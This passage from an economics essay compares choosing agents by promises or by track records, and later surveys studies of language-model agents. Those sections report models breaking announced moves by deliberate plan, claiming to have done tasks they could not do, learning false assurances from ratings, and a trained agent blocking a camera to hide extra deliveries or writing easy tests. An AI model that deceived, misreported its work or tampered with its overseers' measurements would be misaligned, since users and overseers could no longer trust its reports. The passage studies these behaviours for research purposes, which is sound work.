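Goyal and Wahal also looked at sponsors that dismissed one manager and hired another. If these sponsors had kept the managers they dismissed, they would have earned about the same excess returns. Changing managers costs money, so many sponsors would have done slightly better by not switching.

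The optimizer's curse affects the best-looking record as well as the best-looking bid, because the manager with the highest past return has probably been lucky as well as skilled. The earlier formula for discounting a forecast gives a rough idea of how much luck was involved. If the average manager has an excess return of zero, the share of a past return that a sponsor should have expected to last is

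$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}=\frac{0.7}{12.0}\approx0.06$$

where $\tau$ measures how much lasting skill varies between managers and $\sigma$ measures luck. Luck would then account for about sixteen times as much of the variance in past returns as skill. This may be too harsh on the managers, because a skilled one who attracts a lot of new money can run out of good places to invest it.

In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020) followed sponsors' allocation of $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017. The firms that sponsors chose later earned significantly less than other firms they could have chosen. Sponsors were also more likely to hire managers with whom they had personal connections. The study found that these connections mattered about as much as past performance in hiring decisions, but did not lead to higher returns.

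Sponsors may have their own reasons to keep hiring this way. Knittel, Heisler and colleagues (2004) point out in *Why Do Institutional Plan Sponsors Hire and Fire their Investment Managers?* that the people who run a pension plan also answer to others, often a board that knows less about investment than they do. A trustee can easily defend replacing a manager after three bad years, but will have to explain keeping him if the fourth year is bad too. Choosing by track record can therefore protect the trustee even if it doesn't benefit the pensioners.

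All this is evidence about sorting and provides very little information about discipline. If every manager works hard for fear of dismissal, replacing the unlucky ones brings no improvement, as in the two-year bus town when all firms work in the first year. Goyal and Wahal's findings are consistent with that. To measure discipline, researchers would need to compare these managers with others whose clients could never leave. The studies also don't show whether sponsors would have done better by comparing managers' stated plans.

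### An electricity company that began to count past work

Acea, which supplies electricity and water to Rome and the surrounding area, used to award maintenance work on its electricity grid to the contractor that offered the lowest price. The contracts set penalties for poor performance, but Acea never collected them because the Italian courts were so inefficient. After several fatal accidents, Acea introduced new inspections in October 2007. Inspectors checked each site against a list of 136 requirements, which ranged from helmets and warning signs to the materials used. Acea chose the sites at random every week, and chose the inspectors at random to reduce the risk of corruption.

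In *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) analysed almost 9,000 of these inspections of 73 contractors over ten years. At first, contractors met only about 25% of the requirements that inspectors checked, which is a fair indication of what a buyer can get from promises that nobody enforces.

In December 2007 Acea told its contractors that it would use the inspections to award future contracts. The bidder with the highest score would win, where

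$$\text{score}=0.75\left(1-\frac{\text{price offered}}{\text{reserve price}}\right)+0.25\,R$$

The reserve price is the starting price from which firms offer discounts, and $R$ is the share of requirements that the firm met over the past twelve months, weighted by importance. A firm with $R=0.9$ scores 0.075 points more than a firm with $R=0.6$ if they bid the same price. To make up the difference, the second firm has to lower its price by 10% of the reserve price, or €50,000 on a contract with a reserve price of €500,000.

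Contractors began to improve almost at once, though Acea did not hold the first auction under the new rule until 2010. By then they met over 80% of the requirements, and the figure later settled at about 90%. The table gives the results for three of the most frequently inspected categories.

| Period | Site safety | Site regularity | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, before the announcement | 31% | 10% | 33% |
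| After the announcement, price still decides | 75% | 61% | 65% |
| Price and past performance decide | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| After Acea dropped the rule | 96% | 94% | 93% |

The inspections alone can't explain this, because they started two months before the announcement. Contractors also improved most on the requirements with the most weight in the formula, which they had evidently read.

Agents who know what the principal measures may neglect everything else. Andreyanov and colleagues tested for this by comparing Acea's blackouts, which were not part of the formula, with those of other Italian electricity companies. After the reform, Acea's customers had fewer and shorter blackouts relative to the other companies' customers. Acea's water network, where the old system stayed in place, did not improve similarly.

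Nearly all the contractors improved, including those that won most often, so the gain came mainly from discipline. Acea's existing contractors were capable of much better work, so it did not need to find better ones. In an earlier version of the study, Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016) likewise concluded that moral hazard was the main force behind the results.

Acea used the new rule for about a year. Contractors objected to it, and lawyers disputed whether Italian and European law allowed a buyer to score the bidder's history as well as the bid. In 2011 Acea went back to choosing by price, yet compliance remained at about 90% until the data end in 2017. However, inspections continued, and inspectors could now suspend work if they found serious problems. Contractors had also already paid for much of the equipment and organisation that good work required. The continued compliance therefore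 does not show that contractors keep following the rules once their record stops affecting who wins.

### Who paid for the better work

Acea apparently did not pay more for the safer and better work. Just after the announcement, contractors increased their discounts by 6 to 7% of the reserve price, compared with contractors bidding for other Italian utilities. Acea could inspect only firms that were working for it, so a firm that wanted a good score first had to win a contract. Once most firms had good scores, discounts fell back to about their old level. They rose again by 3 to 5% when Acea began to use the scores.

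Andreyanov and colleagues attribute the low prices to how the rule changed competition. When only price counts, a cheap, careless firm can beat a careful, somewhat more expensive one and still make a comfortable profit. If the careful firm gets credit for its record, the cheap firm must accept a smaller profit to win. This explanation requires firms to differ in both cost and quality. If they differed only in cost, the buyer would, in theory, end up paying for the improvement.

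They estimated the size of this effect from 34 auctions held under the new rule in early 2011. The winner's costs were 71.6% of the reserve price, compared with 71.1% in an auction on price alone, and its profit was 1.6% instead of 1.8%. Acea therefore paid more per contract by about 0.2% of the reserve price, which is too little to distinguish from zero. These figures exclude what contractors had already spent on improving their scores. Contractors therefore bore much of the cost of the rule, which explains why they fought it.

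The benefits to the public were probably much larger than any increase in price. Andreyanov and colleagues value the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million a year, which corresponds to about 43 fewer minutes without power per customer, although the paper prints the figure as hours. They add €3.5 to €5.3 million for fewer fatal accidents, but that estimate is much less reliable because they use an engineers' rule of thumb to convert small breaches of safety rules into fatal accidents, then multiply each accident by the four workers on an average site. Under the most pessimistic reading of the price data, the reform cost Acea €2.2 million a year, so the reduction in blackouts alone would justify it.

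The study covers only one company, Acea, whose standards were easy to put on a checklist. An inspector can see whether a worker is wearing a helmet, but the bus council would find it harder to score drivers' courtesy. The study also compares choosing contractors by price alone with choosing them by price and record together. Acea never chose contractors on their records alone, but giving records a quarter of the weight was enough to change how contractors worked.

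### Whether track records shut out newcomers

A firm that has never worked for the buyer has no record to score. If Acea had scored such firms at zero, a newcomer would have had to undercut a rival with $R=0.9$ by 30% of the reserve price. The average winning discount before the reform was 22%, so hardly any newcomer could have won.

Acea instead gave any firm with fewer than seven inspections in the past year the average score of the bidders in that auction, so a newcomer could compete with a typical contractor on price. But a poor contractor with six inspections was better off than an equally poor one with seven. Because inspections were random, firms could not easily control how many they had, but a firm could still keep the number down by taking on less work, or perhaps escape its record by closing and reopening under another name.

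The number of bidders in Acea's auctions stayed at about 11 after the announcement. However, 36 firms that had bid before it never bid again, 34 carried on, and only 3 new ones appeared. The rule probably hurt newcomers less than these figures suggest. The departures were spread over time rather than bunched around the announcement. The firms that left were smaller on average than those that stayed, but the same was true at the Turin utility, which had not adopted the rule. Acea was also still awarding contracts on price alone in this period, so a low score could not yet lose a firm a contract. The auctions that did use the scores ended too soon to show whether the rule hurt newcomers.

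*Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) tested in the laboratory whether selecting suppliers partly on past performance discourages newcomers. Subjects played suppliers that competed on price and quality over repeated rounds, under rules that the researchers varied. Some rules based on past performance did discourage newcomers, but a well-designed rule increased both entry and quality without raising the buyer's costs.

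Counting past performance can help firms that have no record, for example when the buyer gives newcomers an average score. An incumbent that has done poor work will score below a newcomer, so the newcomer can win even if its price is a little higher. In an auction on price alone, the incumbent's poor work would not have counted against it. The newcomer's score has to be temporary, though, or firms with bad records would have good reason to come back as new ones.

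The issue matters well beyond one company, since public purchasing amounted to 19% of the European Union's GDP in 2011, according to FREE Policy Briefs (2014). After a 1994 law, US federal agencies began to record contractors' past performance and share it with each other. European rules largely prevent public buyers from using such records, except when a firm has committed serious misconduct. A European town whose bus firm often runs late may therefore have to disregard this at the next tender and compare only the bids.

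## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to give language models (programs that answer text with text) the roles that students played in Bonn and Pittsburgh. They send the model the rules of the game, its role and the results so far, and ask for a move. Ordinary software then reads the move from the reply, works out the payoffs and includes them in the next message.

These games can easily be repeated thousands of times. A group can also consist of five copies of one model, which makes the candidates for a job as alike as Ferejohn assumed. But each result applies to a particular version of a model, and a newer version may behave differently. Results also depend on the instructions. In most of the games below, the model is told to maximise its own payoff, which amounts to asking it to play an opportunist.

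### Announcements that bind nobody

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each model received a prompt stating what it had publicly announced it would do and what the others had announced, then chose its actual move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 68%, GPT-5 in 64%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 57% and Qwen3-30B in 29%.

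These rates are a weaker measure of honesty than they seem, because the researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations. In one game, each player has five tokens and can contribute any number of them to a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. GPT-5 broke 83% of its announcements in this game. A player that never contributes anything would have the same rate, since one assigned announcement in six was to contribute nothing. If all the announcements had been to contribute nothing, that player would have seemed perfectly honest. By contrast, the Bonn candidates, who handed over about 60% of what they had promised, made their own promises.

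Some broken announcements also harm nobody. In a game called the weakest link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own effort. If a player announces 5 and then sees that another has announced 2, it would lose 4 by keeping its word. If it cuts its effort to 2, it earns 2, and the others earn the same as they would have if it had kept its word.

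Shi and colleagues sorted broken announcements by who gained. Models took 73% of their opportunities to gain without harming the group, 38% of their opportunities to gain at the group's expense, and 28% of their opportunities to make a sacrifice for the group. They also made moves that helped neither themselves nor the group in 19% of the cases where this was possible, though some of these moves were probably mistakes or failed gambles.

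Breaking a promise is classed as harmless on the assumption that everyone else keeps their word, so the category can understate the risk when several agents break their promises at once. In the volunteer's dilemma, volunteers get 0 and the other players get 1, but everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers. A player that withdraws its offer does no harm as long as another volunteer remains. GPT-5-mini withdrew at every such opportunity, so three copies that had all promised to volunteer would all withdraw, and each would lose 5.

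The models seldom acknowledged a broken promise when they explained their moves. GPT-5.1 graded 20,428 of these explanations, and for most models the majority showed little or no awareness of the change from the promised move. The prompt had asked only for brief reasoning, so this is weak evidence about why the models made those moves. It does suggest that a principal who checked an agent's explanations for admissions would miss most broken promises.

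### Ten rounds instead of one

An agent that will play again has a reason to keep its word, as in the model of Aragonès and colleagues. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put groups of five agents through ten rounds of the same six games and let them write their own announcements. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made its announcement in turn, and then chose its move. Afterwards it saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and gave each of the others a trust score, which it saw again before planning the next round.

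The game mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in one game and 15% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 62%, and Llama-4-Maverick from 10% to 99%. The effect of repetition varied just as widely:

| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, sharing a restaurant bill | 100% | 6% in the second, then 12–28% |
| GPT-5.2, paying into a pool | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth |
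| Claude Opus 4.6, paying into a pool | 97–100% | 8% by the tenth |
| Llama-4-Maverick, weakest link | 72% | 10% by the tenth |
| GPT-5.2, weakest link | 57% | 11% by the tenth |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fishing in a shared lake | 95% | 41% by the tenth |
| GPT-5.2, sharing a restaurant bill | 90–100% | no change |
| Llama-4-Maverick, paying into a pool | 83–91% | no change |
| Llama-4-Maverick, going to a bar that may be crowded | 95–100% | no change |
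| GPT-5.2, volunteer's dilemma | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth |

Repetition therefore often reduces promise-breaking, but it may not do so for an untested combination of model and task. The result in the last row fits the game's incentives, because a player that has learned that others will volunteer has less reason to volunteer.

An agent that breaks its promises less often does not necessarily behave better. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of pleasure and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Each diner earns 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 units of pleasure and pays only 1.2 more, so each is tempted to switch.

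When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played the dining game together, they first announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one in about 90% of cases. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. With repetition, the announcements became accurate and trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but everyone still earned 2.

Groups of Llama-4-Maverick did the reverse, announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They broke 98% of their announcements this way and earned 2.99 each. Groups of GPT-5.2 broke 97% and earned 2. A principal who compared the two agents by how often they kept their word would find almost no difference, although Llama-4-Maverick served its group much better.

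An agent that reliably says it will shirk is still useful to a principal who can hire somebody else, but no player in these games could replace another. A player that broke its word risked only being disbelieved in the next round, so the experiment does not show whether models would keep inconvenient promises to avoid losing a job.

In mixed groups, agents also differed in how they interpreted announcements. Llama-4-Maverick tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, as if their announcements were commitments. A single Llama among four copies of GPT-5.2 earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, it earned 0.02 and the others earned 2.62. The gap lasted for all ten rounds and widened when Llama announced last, because it then had more announcements to trust. The gaps were much smaller in most of the other games, where trusting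 an announcement does not benefit the agent that made it.

The agents' private plans usually revealed the deception. In the conditions with the most promise-breaking, over 90% of the broken announcements followed a plan to announce one move and make another. GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma was an exception, with only 4.5% of its broken announcements planned this way. A principal who could read such plans would be warned before the agent acted. However, the prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have encouraged different answers. An agent that learned somebody was reading its plans might also write plans that looked more innocent.

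### When talk changes conduct

Promises can help even when some agents break them. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus in a game like the one in Pittsburgh. Five agents each received 20 tokens per round for 20 rounds. Tokens they put into a common pool grew by 60%, and all five shared the pool equally.

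Without messages, the six models contributed an average of 5.9 tokens. When each agent could send a public message before deciding, the average rose to 14.5. Grok 3's contributions rose from 0.4 tokens to 19, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 10 to 20. No outside authority enforced anything, and each group contained copies of a single model. As with the promises in Feltovich and Giovannoni's game, the messages probably gave the agents a shared standard to meet.

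Qwen Plus still contributed the least, rising from 0 tokens to 5.25, and a third of its public promises were substantially false. Private messages worked less well than public ones for most models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less with them than with no messages. A promise that the whole group can read may create an expectation that a private one does not. Each condition had only about five runs, and the published results include no measure of the variation between them, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

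### Promises without the means to keep them

These agents could all have kept their promises. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that an agent has no way to keep. For example, a user asks a chatbot to remind them tomorrow morning to pay the rent, and the chatbot agrees. But the program runs only when the user writes to it, so it can't send the reminder.

They sent 293 such requests to four small models that anyone can download: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 46% of their replies, promising something impossible in 37% and claiming to have already done it in 9%. The failure rate ranged from 35% for Qwen3.5 9B to 60% for Ministral 3 14B.

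The larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4% of cases, because it usually explained that it could not help later. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.1 Sol did most of the grading, including grading its own replies. The automatic grading was also somewhat too strict, but after Tang and colleagues used human judgements to correct for false alarms, the small models still failed in at least 31% of cases. Requests the researchers wrote themselves produced more failures than requests from real collections, so the overall failure rate depends on what users ask for.

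Even a good type could make a promise of this kind and break it without any bad motive, because neither a dislike of lying nor the threat of dismissal would help the agent keep it. But the principal can detect the problem in advance by comparing the promise with the agent's means. For example, if a bus takes an hour to complete its route, a firm needs six buses to run one every ten minutes. A council can count the firm's buses before it signs the contract, without waiting for a track record.

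Giving an agent the means to keep its promises solves only part of the problem. When the small models had a tool for scheduling reminders, their failure rate fell to 15%. Excluding replies that asked the user for missing details, they still did not use the tool in about 8% of the cases where they promised a reminder that required it, although they could have kept those promises.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies:

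| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can do | −21 points | none | +2 points |
| Also tell it to use the tool or decline | −41 points | −4 points | +9 points |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −43 points | −13 points | +1 point |

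The second remedy made some models decline reminders they could have set. A principal who punishes every unkept promise may likewise end up with agents that promise very little. Checking replies worked best, but the same system chose which replies to rewrite and graded the results, so it would have missed the same errors both times. None of the remedies made the models use the scheduler every time they should have.

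### Voting for a leader

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let groups of models choose among candidates. The groups, usually of eight agents, fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent chose its catch in private, and the remaining fish then multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3. The game ended after six months, or earlier if the group took too much and the fish stock collapsed.

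Four of the agents were candidates, and the prompt gave each a personality. An altruistic candidate put others first, a prosocial one wanted everybody to do well, an individualistic one cared about its own catch, and a competitive one also wanted the others to catch less. Before each month's fishing, every candidate proposed a policy and the other agents voted.

The voters could see the proposed policies but not the personalities. They also had memories of earlier votes, winners, policies, catches and discussions. After each month's fishing, only the leader saw exactly what everyone had caught. The leader then reported the catches to the group and could misreport them, though the group might learn the true figures later. The voters therefore had both promises and a partial record to judge by.

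These are the results for GPT-4o when the prompt told the agents to be honest:

| Leadership | Total catch | Months survived |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected every month | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, average of four personalities | 167 | 3.8 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more fish than groups without leaders and 17% more than groups with permanent leaders. The 17% advantage depends on how often the permanent leader is competitive. In the table, groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups with elections, but groups with a permanent competitive leader depleted their lake almost immediately. Elections helped mainly by preventing this depletion.

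Altruistic and prosocial candidates won most of the votes, while competitive ones often received none. The theory of free promises would predict that voters do worse at avoiding bad candidates, because a competitive candidate could copy a popular policy. The assigned personalities probably explain the difference. A real opportunist would write whatever wins votes, but a model playing a competitive character tends to write a competitive policy.

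Letting the agents deceive each other brought the experiment a little closer to that case, and the benefits of electing leaders then depended on the model. With GPT-4.1, the total catch in groups with elected leaders fell from 178 to 133, compared with 127 in groups without a leader. The groups with elected leaders also survived no longer than the leaderless ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the catch fell only from 213 to 206, although individualistic candidates became more competitive in elections.

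Vote share was strongly correlated with the survival of the lake, at about 0.85. But a candidate with a sensible policy both attracts votes and protects the fish, so the correlation would appear even if voters ignored the record. To find out whether voters rewarded results, a researcher would have to vary last month's catch while keeping the policies the same.

### Managers who never lose

Seyedin and colleagues came closer to a test of re-election by adding a manager to their game. The manager could see what each agent contributed and could spend tokens to punish or reward agents. Every five rounds, the agents held an election for manager. The incumbent defended its record, and all the candidates made speeches and could offer voters private deals. Voters saw the group's total contribution, but not individual contributions or the names of the models. In the standard version, they also saw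 every punishment and reward, with the manager's reasons.

Incumbent managers rarely lost. Single-model groups kept their manager in all 27 elections. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48 elections, and each time the job passed between Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Single-model groups of Qwen Plus with elected managers earned about 30% less, measured above their starting balance, than groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept their managers just as reliably. This record is less damning than it looks, because every challenger was another copy of the incumbent, so voters had nobody better to choose, as in Ferejohn's model. But because voters never dismissed a manager, managers had no reason to fear an election.

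The earnings fit this explanation. Averaged over the six models, each agent gained 295 tokens over the game under an elected manager and 302 under a permanent one. The difference is too small to mean much, but elections clearly did not greatly improve discipline.

In mixed groups, voters could have found a better manager. When the researchers appointed a Qwen Plus manager over Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers, members contributed an average of 10 tokens each, compared with almost 20 under Grok 3. At those levels, each member would earn about 26 tokens per round under Qwen Plus and 32 under Grok 3, before any rewards or punishments. But even the least generous mixed group that held elections contributed an average of 14.85 tokens per member, so full contributions would have earned each member only about 3 more tokens per round. The voters may have kept their managers partly because their groups were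 already doing well.

These results don't show that voters were more likely to keep better managers. All four changes were between two models that ranked among the top three managers by group earnings, so none of them removed a weak manager. Voters also never saw how the same group would have done under another manager, which made it hard to judge how much the manager had contributed to the group's earnings.

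The voting rule also helped incumbents. The candidate with the most votes won, even without a majority, and incumbents could vote for themselves. With five voters, an incumbent that voted for itself needed only one more vote if the other three chose different challengers. Seyedin and colleagues found that challengers did split the vote. A council that wants to judge its bus firm by results can avoid this problem by first voting on whether to keep the firm, and choosing a replacement only if the council votes against keeping it.

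Barro and Ferejohn expected a more valuable office to produce more effort. When the manager received a salary of 5 tokens per round, some of the extra effort went into winning votes. Without a salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered voters private deals. With a salary, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 offered them too, and only GPT-4o never did. Both sides honoured only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end. Voters broke 39%, so agents often did not get the votes they had bargained for, and managers broke 33%.

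### Training on forecasts or on results

None of these experiments directly compares choosing agents by their promises with choosing them by their results. The closest comparison comes from training, where developers reward a model's behaviour to make the model more likely to repeat it. They can base the reward on a judge's prediction of how the behaviour will turn out or on how it did turn out.

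Many chatbots learn from human ratings, which people usually give before acting on the answer. The ratings therefore reflect how well people expect the answer to work out. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues argued in *RLHS* (2025) that this can teach a model to raise those expectations instead of improving the results. In one of their tasks, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a product with a particular feature.

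Suppose a customer wants a television that plays 8K video and the shop has none. The customer might rate an honest answer 3 out of 5 but a false assurance 5, because they discover the truth only at home. Training on these ratings makes false assurances more common. Liang and colleagues found this pattern with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, whose users became more satisfied with the conversation but got less value from their purchases.

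To fix this, they had a language model simulate what would happen after the conversation, and the rater scored the answer only after seeing those consequences. In the television example, the false assurance might now score 1, and the honest answer would still score 3. Models trained this way served users better in shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses, and they also did better in an evaluation with human subjects. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect to help, because the chatbot's assurance changes what the customer expects but not whether the television plays 8K.

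*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, also appeared in 2025 and recommends nearly the opposite. In one of its tasks, an agent on a small grid earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. The designers want only one box delivered, and a camera stops the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that learns from total reward learns to push one box in front of the camera and then deliver others unseen, improving its measured result by interfering with the measurement.

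Ordinary training would give the move that blocks the camera credit for all the rewards that follow. MONA removes this credit. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\delta$ the discount factor and $A_t$ an overseer's judgement of how useful the move will be, the two methods train the agent to maximise

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k\ge0}\delta^k r_{t+k}}_{\text{later results count}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{r_t+A_t}_{\text{the overseer's foresight counts}}$$

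An overseer who sees no good reason to push a box in front of the camera gives the move a low score, and boxes delivered later can't make up for it. With this scoring, the agent in the experiment stopped blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a language model that wrote tests for a piece of software and then the software itself. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When an overseer scored the tests on their own merits, the model no longer gained anything by making them easy.

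The two methods use opposite designs because the agents could interfere with different things. Liang and colleagues waited for the outcome because the shop's chatbot could distort the customer's forecast, while Farquhar and colleagues relied on a forecast because the agent on the grid could tamper with the outcome. A town can face both problems with one bus firm. If the firm writes persuasive bids, the council should wait to see whether the buses arrive on time. But the firm could also improve its punctuality by telling drivers to skip stops when they are late. The council would reward this if it looked only at arrival times, but could forbid it if it read the instruction to drivers beforehand.

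Both remedies have limits. Raters who see simulated consequences will still reward a harmful answer if the harm comes after the simulation ends. MONA doesn't reward an agent for a good move if the overseer fails to foresee its value, and the agent can still earn reward by deceiving the overseer within a single step. Both experiments also concern discipline more than sorting, because training changes the existing agent rather than finding a better one.

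## How AI agents are chosen in use

### Choosing from a list of skills

Most businesses that want an AI agent choose one that somebody else has built, usually a language model combined with instructions and tools. Sometimes an AI agent chooses another agent to do part of a job.

Both kinds of buyer can search a registry. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google announced in 2025, each agent publishes a card that lists its skills. Under Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a server lists each tool's name, description, and input and output formats. A program that needs a contract summarised can look for a matching skill and send the contract in the right format.

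These listings explain how to call an agent, but not how often its answers are right. Mittal (2026) notes in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that they have no field for the agent's success rate, the tasks it does worse on, the evidence for the claim or the date to recheck it. A card shows only whether an agent claims a skill, so a careful agent and a careless one can publish the same card, which makes it cheap talk in the sense used for bus firms.

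Mittal gives the example of a planning agent that reviews a contract and hires another agent to summarise the clauses about compensation. The summary comes back within seconds and is well organised, but it is wrong about which party must compensate the other. Nothing crashes and no error message appears, so the planner copies the mistake into its report.

The second agent could have got the job without lying. Language models often overestimate their own abilities, and the models Tang and colleagues tested promised reminders they had no way to send. A buyer therefore can't solve the problem just by finding an honest agent.

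### Why reliable agents may not pay

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, or "lemons". Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Mittal argues that the same could happen to AI agents.

Suppose reliable agents get 92% of jobs right and unreliable ones 55%, the figures in Mittal's simulation, and that 30% of agents are reliable, as in the bus town. If buyers can't tell the agents apart and pay €1 for each percentage point of expected reliability, every agent is paid €66 per job. A developer that spends €10 per job on a better model and more checking is still paid €66, so it has no reason to spend the money. If all developers reason this way, only unreliable agents remain and the price falls to €55.

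In Mittal's simulation, half of the providers invested in reliability at the start, and almost none did after a few rounds. The simulation used invented numbers and no language models, so it illustrates the argument without testing it. The argument also assumes that buyers never learn from results. A business that sends the same agent a hundred contracts will eventually notice the mistakes, and can then choose by track record instead.

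The first of Mittal's three proposed remedies is a more informative card. It might state that the agent is about 91% accurate on a named test, give the test's date and size, warn that accuracy falls on long documents, and expire after thirty days. The evidence matters most, because anyone can claim 91% accuracy.

The second is screening, in which the buyer sends the agent a task with a known answer, or relies on a third party that has tested the agent. To keep the testers honest, Mittal suggests they publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, and forfeit a deposit if their results turn out to be inflated.

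Screening works only if it costs an unreliable agent more than a reliable one. Let $g$ be what an agent gains if buyers think it is reliable, $c_H$ the cost to a reliable agent of earning a credential, and $c$ the extra cost to an unreliable one. The credential separates the two when

$$c_H\le g\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_H+c>g$$

so that it is worth having for reliable agents and not worth faking for the others.

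Suppose an agent must answer ten new questions correctly to pass a test, and looking reliable is worth €370 to it over its next ten jobs. A reliable agent passes with probability $0.92^{10}\approx0.43$ and needs 2.3 attempts on average. An unreliable one passes with probability $0.55^{10}\approx0.0025$ and needs about 395. If each attempt costs €1, only the reliable agent will find the test worthwhile, because the unreliable one would expect to spend more than €370 to pass. Without a fee, the test would not separate the two, because the unreliable agent could keep trying until it passed, and software can take a short test hundreds of times in an afternoon.

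Checking becomes more valuable when agents hire other agents. If three agents work in sequence and each is right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only 61% of the time, assuming independent errors. A check that catches half the errors at each step raises this to 79%.

The third remedy is reputation, which makes a false claim costly later. By Mittal's rough calculation, an agent that overclaims can expect to lose about

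$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,p\,g$$

in future business, where $p$ is the chance per period that somebody catches it and $\delta$ is its discount factor. With $\delta=0.9$, this exceeds the gain $g$ if $p$ is more than about 11%. Even occasional checks could therefore be enough, provided that the agent can't come back under another name.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Software agents can easily change names. On some blockchain-based markets, anyone can register a new agent at little cost, without saying who controls it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask when the prospect of future income still keeps such an agent honest.

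In their model, a better reputation brings an agent more business. Let $v$ be the value of the business it handles per period. If it stays honest, it earns a fee $f$ on each unit. It can also take a share $\theta$ of everything that clients have entrusted to it, pay a cost $\kappa$ to restart, and continue with the small amount of business that a newcomer gets. In a simplified version where reputations hardly change through honest work, cheating pays if

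$$\theta v-\kappa+\beta W_0>\frac{f v}{1-\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $W_0$ is the value of starting again as a newcomer. The right-hand side is the value of all the honest fees, now and in the future.

Gatta and colleagues use $\theta=0.7$ and $f=0.06$ as their standard case. To put this in euros, suppose the most trusted agent handles €100,000 per period and a newcomer handles €1,000. Restarting costs €5,000 in their standard case, and the table also shows the results if restarting is free.

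| Discount factor | Cost of restarting | Cheating pays for an agent that handles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | €5,000 | more than €44,600 |
| 0.95 | €5,000 | no amount |
| 0.90 | nothing | any amount |
| 0.95 | nothing | less than €26,600 |

In the first row, an agent that handles €20,000 can expect a total of €12,000 from honest fees and €9,540 from cheating, so it stays honest. Once its good record has brought it €100,000 of business, honest fees are worth €60,000 and cheating is worth €65,540, so clients who trusted the agent because of its record now have reason to watch it more closely.

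A better reputation makes cheating more tempting if $\theta$ is larger than $f/(1-\beta)$, and less tempting if it is smaller. With $\theta = 0.7$ and a discount factor $\beta$ of 0.90, $f/(1-\beta)$ is 0.6, so temptation grows with reputation. With a discount factor of 0.95, $f/(1-\beta)$ is 1.2, so temptation shrinks. Whether cheating is profitable also depends on the cost of restarting and on what a newcomer can earn.

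The last row shows that free identities do damage even when agents are patient. A newcomer can take €700 of its first €1,000, vanish, and do the same next period under another name. Repeating this forever is worth €14,000, compared with €1,200 for honest work. A restart cost just above €640 would make cheating less profitable than honest work, since a cheat takes €700 but gives up a €60 fee. If the market charged this as an entry fee, however, honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

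A market can also punish cheating too lightly by letting the agent keep its name. Suppose an agent has a long history and a score of 0.9 out of 1, and each period's rating counts for a tenth of its score. If it steals from its clients and is rated zero, its score drops to 0.81, and in the model its business falls by only about 5%. If it had to restart as a newcomer, it would lose nearly all its business. A market that averages ratings should therefore exclude agents that steal, rather than only lower their scores.

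Another option is to require a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. In the first row, a deposit of about 8% of the business an agent handles would be just enough to keep even the largest agent honest, if locking up the money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per period. But deposits make honest work less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues show that agents who always stay honest then invest less in quality. They also invest less as their score rises, because they have less to gain from raising it further.

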